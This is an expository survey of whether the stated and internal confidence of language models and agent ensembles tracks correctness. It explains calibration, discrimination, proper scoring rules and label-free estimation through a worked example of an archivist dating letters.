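# Whether the Confidence of Language Models and Agent Ensembles Tracks Correctness, and How to Measure It Without Labels

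## What it means for confidence to track correctness

Calibration is the match between the confidence attached to a set of answers and the share of them that are right. Meteorologists developed the idea to judge rain forecasts, and researchers now apply it to large language models and to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. A model can assign a probability to its own answer, and agreement among several models can also seem to be evidence that an answer is right. The standard way to test either signal is to compare it with correctness on questions with known answers.

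Suppose an archive has 10,000 undated letters. An AI assistant dates one of them to the 1840s with 90% confidence, and three other agents examine the letter and give the same decade. The archivist has no answer key and must decide whether to write "1840s" in the catalogue. The 90% is uninformative until someone knows how often dates given that confidence are right. The agreement may not be evidence that the date is right either, because models can agree when they share a bias, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) points out.

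A *label* is a trusted mark saying whether an answer is correct. For example, a historian who finds a postmark from 1862 marks "1840s" wrong. *Stated confidence* is the probability of being right that a model gives in words or numbers when asked, such as the 90% in the archivist's example. Many papers call it verbalized confidence. An *ensemble* is several models or agents, or several runs of one, whose answers are combined, such as the four agents that dated the letter. *Reliability* is the probability that a given model or agent answers a given kind of question correctly, so an agent that correctly dates eight in ten of the archive's letters has a reliability of 80% on them. Some papers use "reliability" much more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), it covers whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, copes with changed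 conditions and fails predictably, and how much harm its failures do.

### Calibration, ranking and reliance

People often confuse three questions: whether the confidence is calibrated, whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones, and whether anyone should rely on the answer. They can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on all three.

If the assistant is calibrated, nine in ten of the dates it gives at 90% confidence are right. Whether this holds depends on which group of dates is counted. Suppose four-fifths of the letters dated at 90% confidence are business letters, where the assistant is right 95% of the time, and the rest are family letters, where it is right 70% of the time. Over the whole collection, it is right 90% of the time, as its confidence implies. But an archivist who relied on that confidence for a box of family letters would find about three in ten of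 the dates wrong, instead of the expected one in ten.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. An assistant that reports more confidence in the dates it gets right than in those it gets wrong discriminates well, even if all its confidence figures are far too high. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) frames this as the question "Can confidence separate success from failure?"

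Neither property brings the other with it. Imagine three assistants that each date the same 20 letters and each get 12 right.

| Assistant | Confidence it gives | Calibrated? | Chance that a random right date has higher confidence than a random wrong one (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every letter | Yes | 50% |
| B | 99% on the 12 right dates, 95% on the 8 wrong ones | No | 100% |
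| C | 90% on ten letters (nine right), 30% on the other ten (three right) | Yes | 81% |

Assistant A is based on an example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), which shows that perfectly calibrated confidence can have no discrimination at all. Its 60% is well calibrated but doesn't help the archivist choose which letters to check. Assistant B sorts the letters perfectly, but anyone who took its 95% at face value would make eight errors. Measures of ranking don't detect this fault. Glahn (2004), reviewing a handbook on forecast verification, objected to its heavy use of the ROC, a curve that shows how well forecasts separate events from non-events, because poorly calibrated forecasts can look as good on it as well-calibrated ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level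 Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses just two answers, one right and one wrong, to show that calibration and discrimination can each occur without the other.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Yona and colleagues want evaluations of methods for reducing false answers to put discrimination first. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that discrimination is harder to interpret and less useful once a system is in use. Much depends on whether labels are available. An archivist with a few dozen labelled letters would soon learn that B's 99% means "right" and its 95% means "wrong", which would make B the best of the three. Labels can't improve A in this way, because it gives every letter the same score. Without labels, the archivist has to take the scores at face value, and B is the most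 dangerous of the three because it gives wrong answers a score of 95%.

Researchers use the word "calibration" in different ways. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) use it for how well confidence ranks answers, and note that other work uses it for how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. A reader who sees a model described as "well calibrated" therefore needs to check which quantity the researchers measured.

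*Trustworthiness* is whether relying on an answer is warranted for a particular use, given its stakes and conditions. Calibrated 90% confidence is more than enough for sorting letters into boxes but weak grounds for dating a disputed will in court. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines a model as trustworthy only with respect to a stated contract, meaning something the model is supposed to do, and counts trust as warranted only if the model's ability to keep that contract is what causes the trust. Meteorologists similarly distinguish a forecast's quality from its value. The website of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. It also notes that a distorted forecast can be useful,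 since forecasting fog too often may be justified at an airport where missing it would have serious consequences.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) separates trust, which is a state of the user, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system. It uses "trust calibration" for the fit between people's reliance and what the system can do. This differs from the calibration of a model's confidence, but the two are connected. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that well-calibrated confidence would let users rely on what a model states, provided they also believe that the stated confidence indicates accuracy. Making people more wary is a poor substitute. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look for health information, lower trust may lead them to avoid a system altogether without making them better at deciding when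 to use it.

### A definition from weather forecasting

W. E. Cooke's 1906 work was long considered the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that some of the reasoning is older. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau looked for a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. He proposed what is now called the Brier score. He also compared forecast probabilities with how often it rained. In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained after only half of those that gave rain a probability of 80% or more, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that even a good match between probabilities and observed frequencies would not show how useful the forecasts were,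 because forecasts that are rarely near 0% or 100% help people less.

Machine-learning papers still cite the definition of calibration that the statistician Dawid gave in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* in 1982. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid noted that some people called this property reliability, a term still used in meteorology. He also saw that a forecaster can pass this test by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day, which is how assistant A passes it.

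DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, described a well-calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions people can accept "at face value". To compare such forecasters, they introduced refinement. Roughly, one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another if its probabilities spread further towards 0 and 1. Assistant C is more refined than assistant A. They also pointed out that averaging two calibrated forecasters can spoil the calibration. Suppose one forecaster always gives 0% or 100% and is always right, and another gives 60% every day in a place where it rains on 60% of days. Their average on rainy days is 80%, but it always rains on days with that average. Averaging the confidences of several agents can spoil calibration in the same way.

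### Why labels are often missing

Such tests are easy to run on weather forecasts because forecasters make many predictions about the same sort of event, and every prediction gets its label the next day. The archivist has many answers but no labels, as do most people who use language models for new work.

Labels are most often unavailable because they require someone who knows the answer or can find it, and experts are slow and expensive. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes human labels as hard to obtain in highly specialised fields. The problem also arises in fairly ordinary research. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) considers a researcher who uses language models to infer people's ethnicity from their names. In a new population, the researcher has no true labels to check against, and coding a sample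 by hand takes a good deal of work. Labels from an earlier project may not help either, because *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) warns that calibration learned on one kind of task may transfer poorly to another.

Some questions have no answer yet. Kong and colleagues illustrate their method with two predictors of whether an investment will double in value. No expert can tell today whether such a prediction is correct, and the investor has to decide before the outcome is known.

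In other tasks, the marker can't check the answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* observes that people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually lack the medical knowledge to verify the reply. Yona and colleagues expect the problem to grow, since more sophisticated outputs are harder for users to verify. A label from a marker who can't judge the answer is worse than no label if everyone treats it as the truth.

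For some tasks, "correct" has no settled meaning. Standard calibration measures need a confidence and a correctness mark for each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that both are hard to define for open-ended writing, where many responses are valid. An editor who asks for a good summary of the letters can't define a correct answer as easily as the archivist can define a correct date.

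### Three tasks that share the name "label-free calibration"

A *label-free* method uses the answers and confidences of models but no labels for the questions at hand. Papers on label-free calibration pursue at least three different aims. For the archive, these would be to estimate what share of the assistant's dates are right (say, "about 75%"), to measure the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, and to replace the 90% on each letter with a better figure.

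Estimating accuracy is the oldest of these. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces it to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates how reliable each annotator is from the pattern of their disagreements. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) defines the task as estimating a model's accuracy on unlabeled data as closely as possible. It treats finding the individual errors as a separate problem, which is the more useful one for the archivist. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) is a recent example of the accuracy task. It has models read the symbols on eye charts and examines whether a model's agreement with the majority can stand in for its accuracy when there is no answer key.

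Calibration error is harder to measure without labels, because the usual estimators compare each confidence with a known outcome. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses labelled data from one setting to estimate the error in another, where the mix of categories has changed and only unlabelled data is available. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) estimates the calibration error for each item in an unlabelled pool to choose which items people should label next.

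Several recent methods correct a language model's confidence, and each needs a substitute for the missing labels. Kong and colleagues adjust a stronger model using a weaker one that they assume to be well calibrated. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model, which is the language model before its developers train it further to follow instructions and please raters. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

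Success at one task does not carry over to the others. Suppose the assistant states 60% confidence on half of the letters and is right about 90% of them, and states 90% on the other half and is right about 60%. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so a perfect estimate of accuracy would not reveal the problem, even though every stated confidence is off by 30 points. A correction can improve the confidences without showing how large the error was or how much of it remains. It can also remove the calibration error without helping anyone decide which dates to check. If an archivist knew that the overall accuracy was 75% and wrote that figure on every letter, the calibration error over the whole collection would be zero, but the letters would all have the same confidence.

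## Getting a confidence figure from a model

Any test of confidence requires a number for each answer, which can be obtained from a language model in several ways. These methods need different kinds of access and amounts of computation, and they often give conflicting results. Suppose the assistant dates a letter to the 1840s and the archivist records five signals for that answer. The figures in the last column are invented for illustration.

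| Signal | How the archivist gets it | Access needed | Extra cost | Figure for this letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number along with the date | Text only | A few words of output | 95% |
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities of the pieces of text in "1840s" | Token probabilities | Almost none | 72% |
| Probability of "True" | Ask whether "1840s" is correct and read the probability of the word "True" | Token probabilities | One short query | 81% |
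| Self-consistency | Ask ten times and take the share of the commonest answer | Text only | Nine more answers | 60% |
| Probe | Feed the model's internal activations to a small trained predictor | The model's weights, and labels for training | Almost none once trained | 55% |

Stated confidence is the easiest to get. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt: "Answer the question and provide your confidence (0–100)." Asking for confidence this way works with any chat model, including the many commercial ones that don't reveal token probabilities.

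A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If "1840s" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is 0.72. Longer answers get lower products, so "the letter dates from the 1840s" would score lower although it means the same thing. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.85 for "1840s". Both figures measure how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely the answer is to be right. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 over a dataset, so an answer's score also depends on the other answers in the dataset.

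One way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model, in a separate question, whether a proposed answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to "True". Later papers credit this method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Because the question is directly about correctness, the length of the answer affects the figure less.

*Self-consistency* is the share of a model's repeated answers to one question that give the most common answer. For free text, this requires deciding which answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws 50 responses to each question, uses a second language model to reduce sentences to short answers, and groups the answers that mean the same. "The 1840s" and "between 1840 and 1849" would count as the same answer. If six of the archivist's ten answers mean the 1840s, three the 1850s and one the 1830s, the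 confidence is 60%. A related measure, semantic entropy, accounts for the whole spread of answers. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share, and comes to about 1.3 bits here. If the other four answers had named four different decades, the confidence would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.8 bits. Entropy isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be checked directly. Both measures miss an error that the model repeats every time.

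A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations and fit the probe's weights to predict whether each of the model's answers is right. Of the five signals, only the probe needs labels before it can produce a figure.

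Published measurements support the spread in the table. When Hobelsberger and colleagues gave school maths problems to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and its rescaled token score averaged 64.6%, while its accuracy was between 65% and 69%. The signals also differ in how well they rank answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this for Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions using AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Stated confidence scored 0.554, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The entropy of the model's first-token probabilities scored 0.701, and probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837 depending on where in the model they read. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for self-consistency, but an archivist could not reproduce that method without an answer key,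 because it counts how many of ten samples were correct rather than how many agreed.

### What post-training changed

Most people use post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further. Early work suggested that this further training makes a model's confidence less well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, but OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report later showed that training on human feedback had made calibration worse. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence post-trained models state is better calibrated than their token probabilities. However, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence tended to be too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty.

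Those studies tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so the format itself might have worsened calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of the format from that of post-training. They tested six open-weight models in base and post-trained versions, running the post-trained ones with and without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turns from an assistant's. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. On multiple-choice exam questions, it averaged about 6 points for the base models, 19 for the post-trained models without the template and 22 with it, so most of the increase came from post-training. The error varied widely between models. With the template, it was 11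 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 42 for Gemma 3 4B.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the kind of training matters. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a base model's answers agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by making that answer slightly less likely whenever its share is 70%. Ordinary training optimises this prediction, so it should already have removed an error this easy to correct. The argument assumes that the model can predict the distribution of its answers in advance. It doesn't apply to training that maximises a reward or a preference score, because more accurate probabilities don't increase either one.

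Their experiments, more than 650 in all, largely fit this account. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated even with a billion parameters or fewer, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate example answers stayed better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between answers, which became significantly miscalibrated. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step on maths problems, becoming underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples, so reading that share as a probability would understate how reliable the answer was.

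Tian and colleagues' remedy has not held up as a general rule. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when its token probability was measured. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed which signal was better calibrated. It also changed how the token scores ranked the answers, raising their AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. A claim that one signal is better than the other therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt used to measure token probability.

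Developers rarely publish calibration results for current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Choosing the scale, the wording and the turn

Many people can use only stated confidence, and the way they ask for it affects the number. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, models mostly repeat a few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, and each one's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. A scale of 0 to 5 separated right answers from wrong ones worst. A scale of 0 to 20 did better than 0 to 100 for every model, but the gain was modest. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means that confidence captures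 all the information available from the task. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't make the models spread out their ratings, which still clustered near 100.

Confidence expressed in words must be converted to numbers, which can introduce error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly from 0 to 100%. A model that chose "very high" for an answer it had a 90% chance of getting right would look overconfident by ten points. A badly chosen format can even make the answers themselves less accurate. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models to choose from ten verbal classes, and the accuracy of five of them fell below 5%. The models had answered most questions correctly when they gave their confidence as a percentage.

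Rewording the request for confidence matters less, at least for strong models. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two wordings on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet with 100 queries, and the scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The paper treats this as reassuring, but the correlation would be just as high if one wording added ten points to every score. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same wording for both. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence less robust to rewording the request for confidence (a score of 0.913) than to rewording the request for an answer (0.986).

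Models also tend to report higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by an average of 16 points for the probability of "True", 18 for percentages and 27 for verbal labels. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the difference, because when Kim and Kang repeated models' own answers within the assistant's turn, average confidence changed by at most 2 points. An archivist checking a model's date for a letter could therefore open a new conversation and present the date as their own guess, writing, "I think this letter dates from the 1840s. How likely is that to be right?"

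This lowered calibration error in the experiment, but the test was favourable. The models rated all four options of every question, three of which were wrong, so a general drop in confidence would have reduced the error even if it didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone deciding which dates to check needs evidence that the new turn improves the ranking of answers by confidence.

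### Before or after reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, so they can be asked for their confidence either before or after reasoning. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that the two requests concern different probabilities. The figure given before reasoning should be the chance that the model will solve the problem, given only the question. The figure given afterwards should be the chance that this particular answer is right, given the question, the reasoning and the answer. Suppose the assistant dates a certain letter correctly in seven attempts out of ten. Before reasoning, the right figure is always 70%. Afterwards, it might be 95% if the assistant found a postmark and 40% if it relied on the handwriting. The earlier figure could help the archivist decide which letters to give to the assistant, and the later one could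 show which dates to check.

Finlay and colleagues trained models to give both numbers. They rewarded the models for making the earlier number match their success rate over several attempts and the later number match the correctness of the single answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the later number's calibration error on maths problems fell from 21 points to 3. Swapping the two targets led to higher calibration error on all three sets of questions unlike the training data, for both model sizes. But the smaller model did slightly better on the maths problems with the targets swapped, so the evidence for the original targets comes mainly from unfamiliar questions.

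In a model without such training, confidence before reasoning can rank answers worse than chance. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens those that earn a reward, in this case for correct final answers. On four maths benchmarks, the AUROC of its confidence before reasoning ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Values below 0.5 mean that the model tended to be more confident about the problems it failed. A user could reverse the ranking if labels revealed the problem, but without labels, someone who checked the least confident answers first would tend to check correct ones.

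Rewarding calibrated confidence during training often gives disappointing results, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The "prior" is the spread of confidence values that a model gives before reinforcement learning begins. In the three reasoning models studied, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and confidence in wrong answers also clustered near the top of the scale.

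One common reward is *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given at 95% earns −0.90, and the same answer given at 20% earns −0.04, so the reward favours low confidence when the answer is wrong. But the model learns only from the confidence values it produces. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes the model towards or away from a value in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If the model writes "20%" once in a thousand responses, training barely pushes it towards that value. In their experiment with Qwen3-8B, this reward reduced the calibration error but did not improve the ranking. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

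They solve this by teaching the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each with the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a question that the model solves half the time, right responses get 75% and wrong ones 25%. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence value. This improved both calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

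Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B provides similar evidence. The planned version left out questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. An unplanned follow-up included those questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model then almost always gave its confidence as 5% or 95% and answered fewer questions correctly. These models seem to need training examples with low confidence to learn to report it. Producing such examples requires labels, so the approach is hard to use on an archive where nobody knows the dates.

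### Why the stated number can depart from what the model encodes

Confidence figures cluster most heavily at the top of the scale in small models. Cacioli tested seven post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. The models gave a confidence of 95% or more for an average of 91.7% of their answers, and for at least 72% in every model. Rescaling can't fix this, just as it couldn't for assistant A, which gave every letter the same score. The study used one short prompt and always took the model's most probable output, so a fuller prompt might do better.

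In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that the missing information is inside the model but does not reach the stated number. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, the models only answered questions, and Miao and Ungar trained a probe to predict from the activations how often the models would be right over 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. In another condition, the models stated how confident they were of solving a problem without solving it, and a second probe was trained to predict that number.

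The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Miao and Ungar found a cosine similarity below 0.04 between the accuracy and confidence directions at every layer of the model. This alone is limited evidence that the model represents the two concepts separately, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and a single pair of directions can miss overlap between concepts. They therefore compared ten directions for each concept and found the two sets almost as far apart as random ones.

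They then changed the stated confidence by altering the model's activations. By comparing activations when a model gave high and low confidence on the same question, they obtained a "steering vector", which they could add to the activations to raise the stated confidence or subtract to lower it. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 48% without steering and ranged from 18% to 88% depending on the steering strength. They used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and chose the strength that would bring the stated confidence to that target. On competition maths problems, the expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

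The experiment shows that stated confidence can change independently of what the model encodes about its accuracy. Steering is less useful as a practical method, because all the new information comes from the probe. Anyone with the labels to train a probe could report the probe's estimate directly.

Miao and Ungar also report that asking for a solution and a confidence figure together made the two directions point opposite ways, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their combined prompt asked for the confidence figure first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave the figure. The result is a reason to ask for a forecast of success in a separate query. It provides little evidence about the confidence a model gives after answering.

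For that case, the best evidence is more favourable to stated confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, worked mainly with the larger Gemma 3 27B. They found that the model forms an assessment just after the end of its answer and retrieves it later, when it has to state a confidence. When they replaced the activations at that point with those from a question where the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was the same. Activations there explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for token probabilities, so stated confidence reflected more than token probabilities. It was also somewhat useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for token probability.

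The two studies are compatible because Miao and Ungar's models predicted their success before they had an answer, while Gemma assessed an answer that was already written. A model can also assess its answer sensibly and still convert that assessment into too high a number. Neither study tested a model as large as the leading commercial ones, whose developers keep the activations private.

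## Scoring confidence against known answers

Once the archivist has a confidence and a label for each answer, scoring the confidence takes only arithmetic. Suppose the assistant dates 100 letters whose decades the archivist already knows from postmarks. It gives 90% confidence on 60 letters and gets 45 right, and it gives 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 24 right. Overall, it gets 69 of the 100 right.

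In the formulas below, *c* is the confidence in an answer, a number from 0 to 1, and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *N* is the number of answers.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A single answer can't show whether 0.9 was the right confidence for it, because the answer is either right or wrong. The usual measures therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.

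| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here, the 0.6 point lies on it and the 0.9 point lies below it, so the assistant is overconfident when its stated confidence is 90%. A point above the diagonal would mean underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ answers with mean confidence *c*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ, then

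ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

For the 100 letters, this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so the confidence is off by an average of 9 percentage points.

Some papers report the root-mean-square calibration error instead. It squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMSCE = √( Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ)² )

This gives √(0.6 × 0.0225) = 0.116. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, which suits uses where one badly wrong confidence does more harm than several slightly wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses this formula with 20 equal-width bins. The same answers have an error of 0.09 by one formula and 0.116 by the other, so a reader needs to know which formula each paper used before comparing their calibration errors.

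Neither number shows the direction of the error. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 0.78 − 0.69 = +0.09, and the plus sign means overconfidence. A badly calibrated model can still have a signed gap of zero.

### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

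Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *z*)²

Each of the 45 right answers at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and each of the 15 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 0.6, each of the 24 right answers adds 0.16, and each of the 16 wrong ones adds 0.36. The sum is 22.2, and more than half of it comes from the 15 wrong answers at 0.9. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.222, and lower scores are better.

A Brier score on its own is hard to interpret because it depends on several things at once. In 1973, Murphy separated them by splitting the score into three terms, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use to explain why calibration is not enough:

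Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term, Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ)², is the square of the RMSCE and equals 0.0135. Many papers call it "reliability". Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall accuracy *a*, and equals Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)² = 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. It is subtracted, so the score is lower when confidence separates letters the assistant usually dates correctly from letters it often gets wrong. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*) = 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139 and depends only on the assistant's accuracy. The score is therefore 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222. The split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here, and approximate otherwise.

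AUROC measures discrimination directly. The archivist pairs every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, the wrong answer does in 360, and 1,059 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (720 + 529.5)/2,139 = 0.58, a little better than chance.

Suppose the archivist replaces the assistant's figures, either by writing 0.69, the overall accuracy, on every letter or by keeping the two groups and correcting 0.9 to 0.75.

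| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as stated | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 on every letter | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

Like assistant A's constant 60%, the constant 0.69 brings the ECE to zero but gives every letter the same confidence. The Brier score improves too, because removing the calibration error lowers it by 0.0135 and losing the resolution raises it by only 0.0054. Only the AUROC shows the lost resolution. The Brier score is better for the corrected figures than for the constant, as it should be, while the ECE is zero for both. The archivist chose the new figures using the same 100 labels, so those zeros are flattering, and both would show some error on new letters.

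### Why a proper score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model reports *c*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

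The model's report doesn't affect the second part, and the first part is zero only when *c* = *q*. If the assistant has a 75% chance of dating a letter correctly, reporting 0.75 gives an expected score of 0.1875 and reporting 0.9 gives 0.21.

The plain difference |*c* − *z*| lacks this property. For an answer with a 75% chance of being correct, reporting 0.75 gives an expected score of 0.375, while reporting 1 gives 0.25. A model trained to minimise that score would learn to report 100% confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. But it gives an infinite penalty to a wrong answer with 100% confidence, which makes it awkward for language models that often report 100% confidence.

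A proper score rewards a model for reporting its confidence accurately, whether or not its answers are correct. A model that gets every question wrong and always reports zero confidence has a perfect Brier score. Finlay and colleagues train their models with a squared-error reward and a separate reward for correct answers, which prevents training from moving towards this outcome. For the same reason, a Brier score means little without the model's accuracy.

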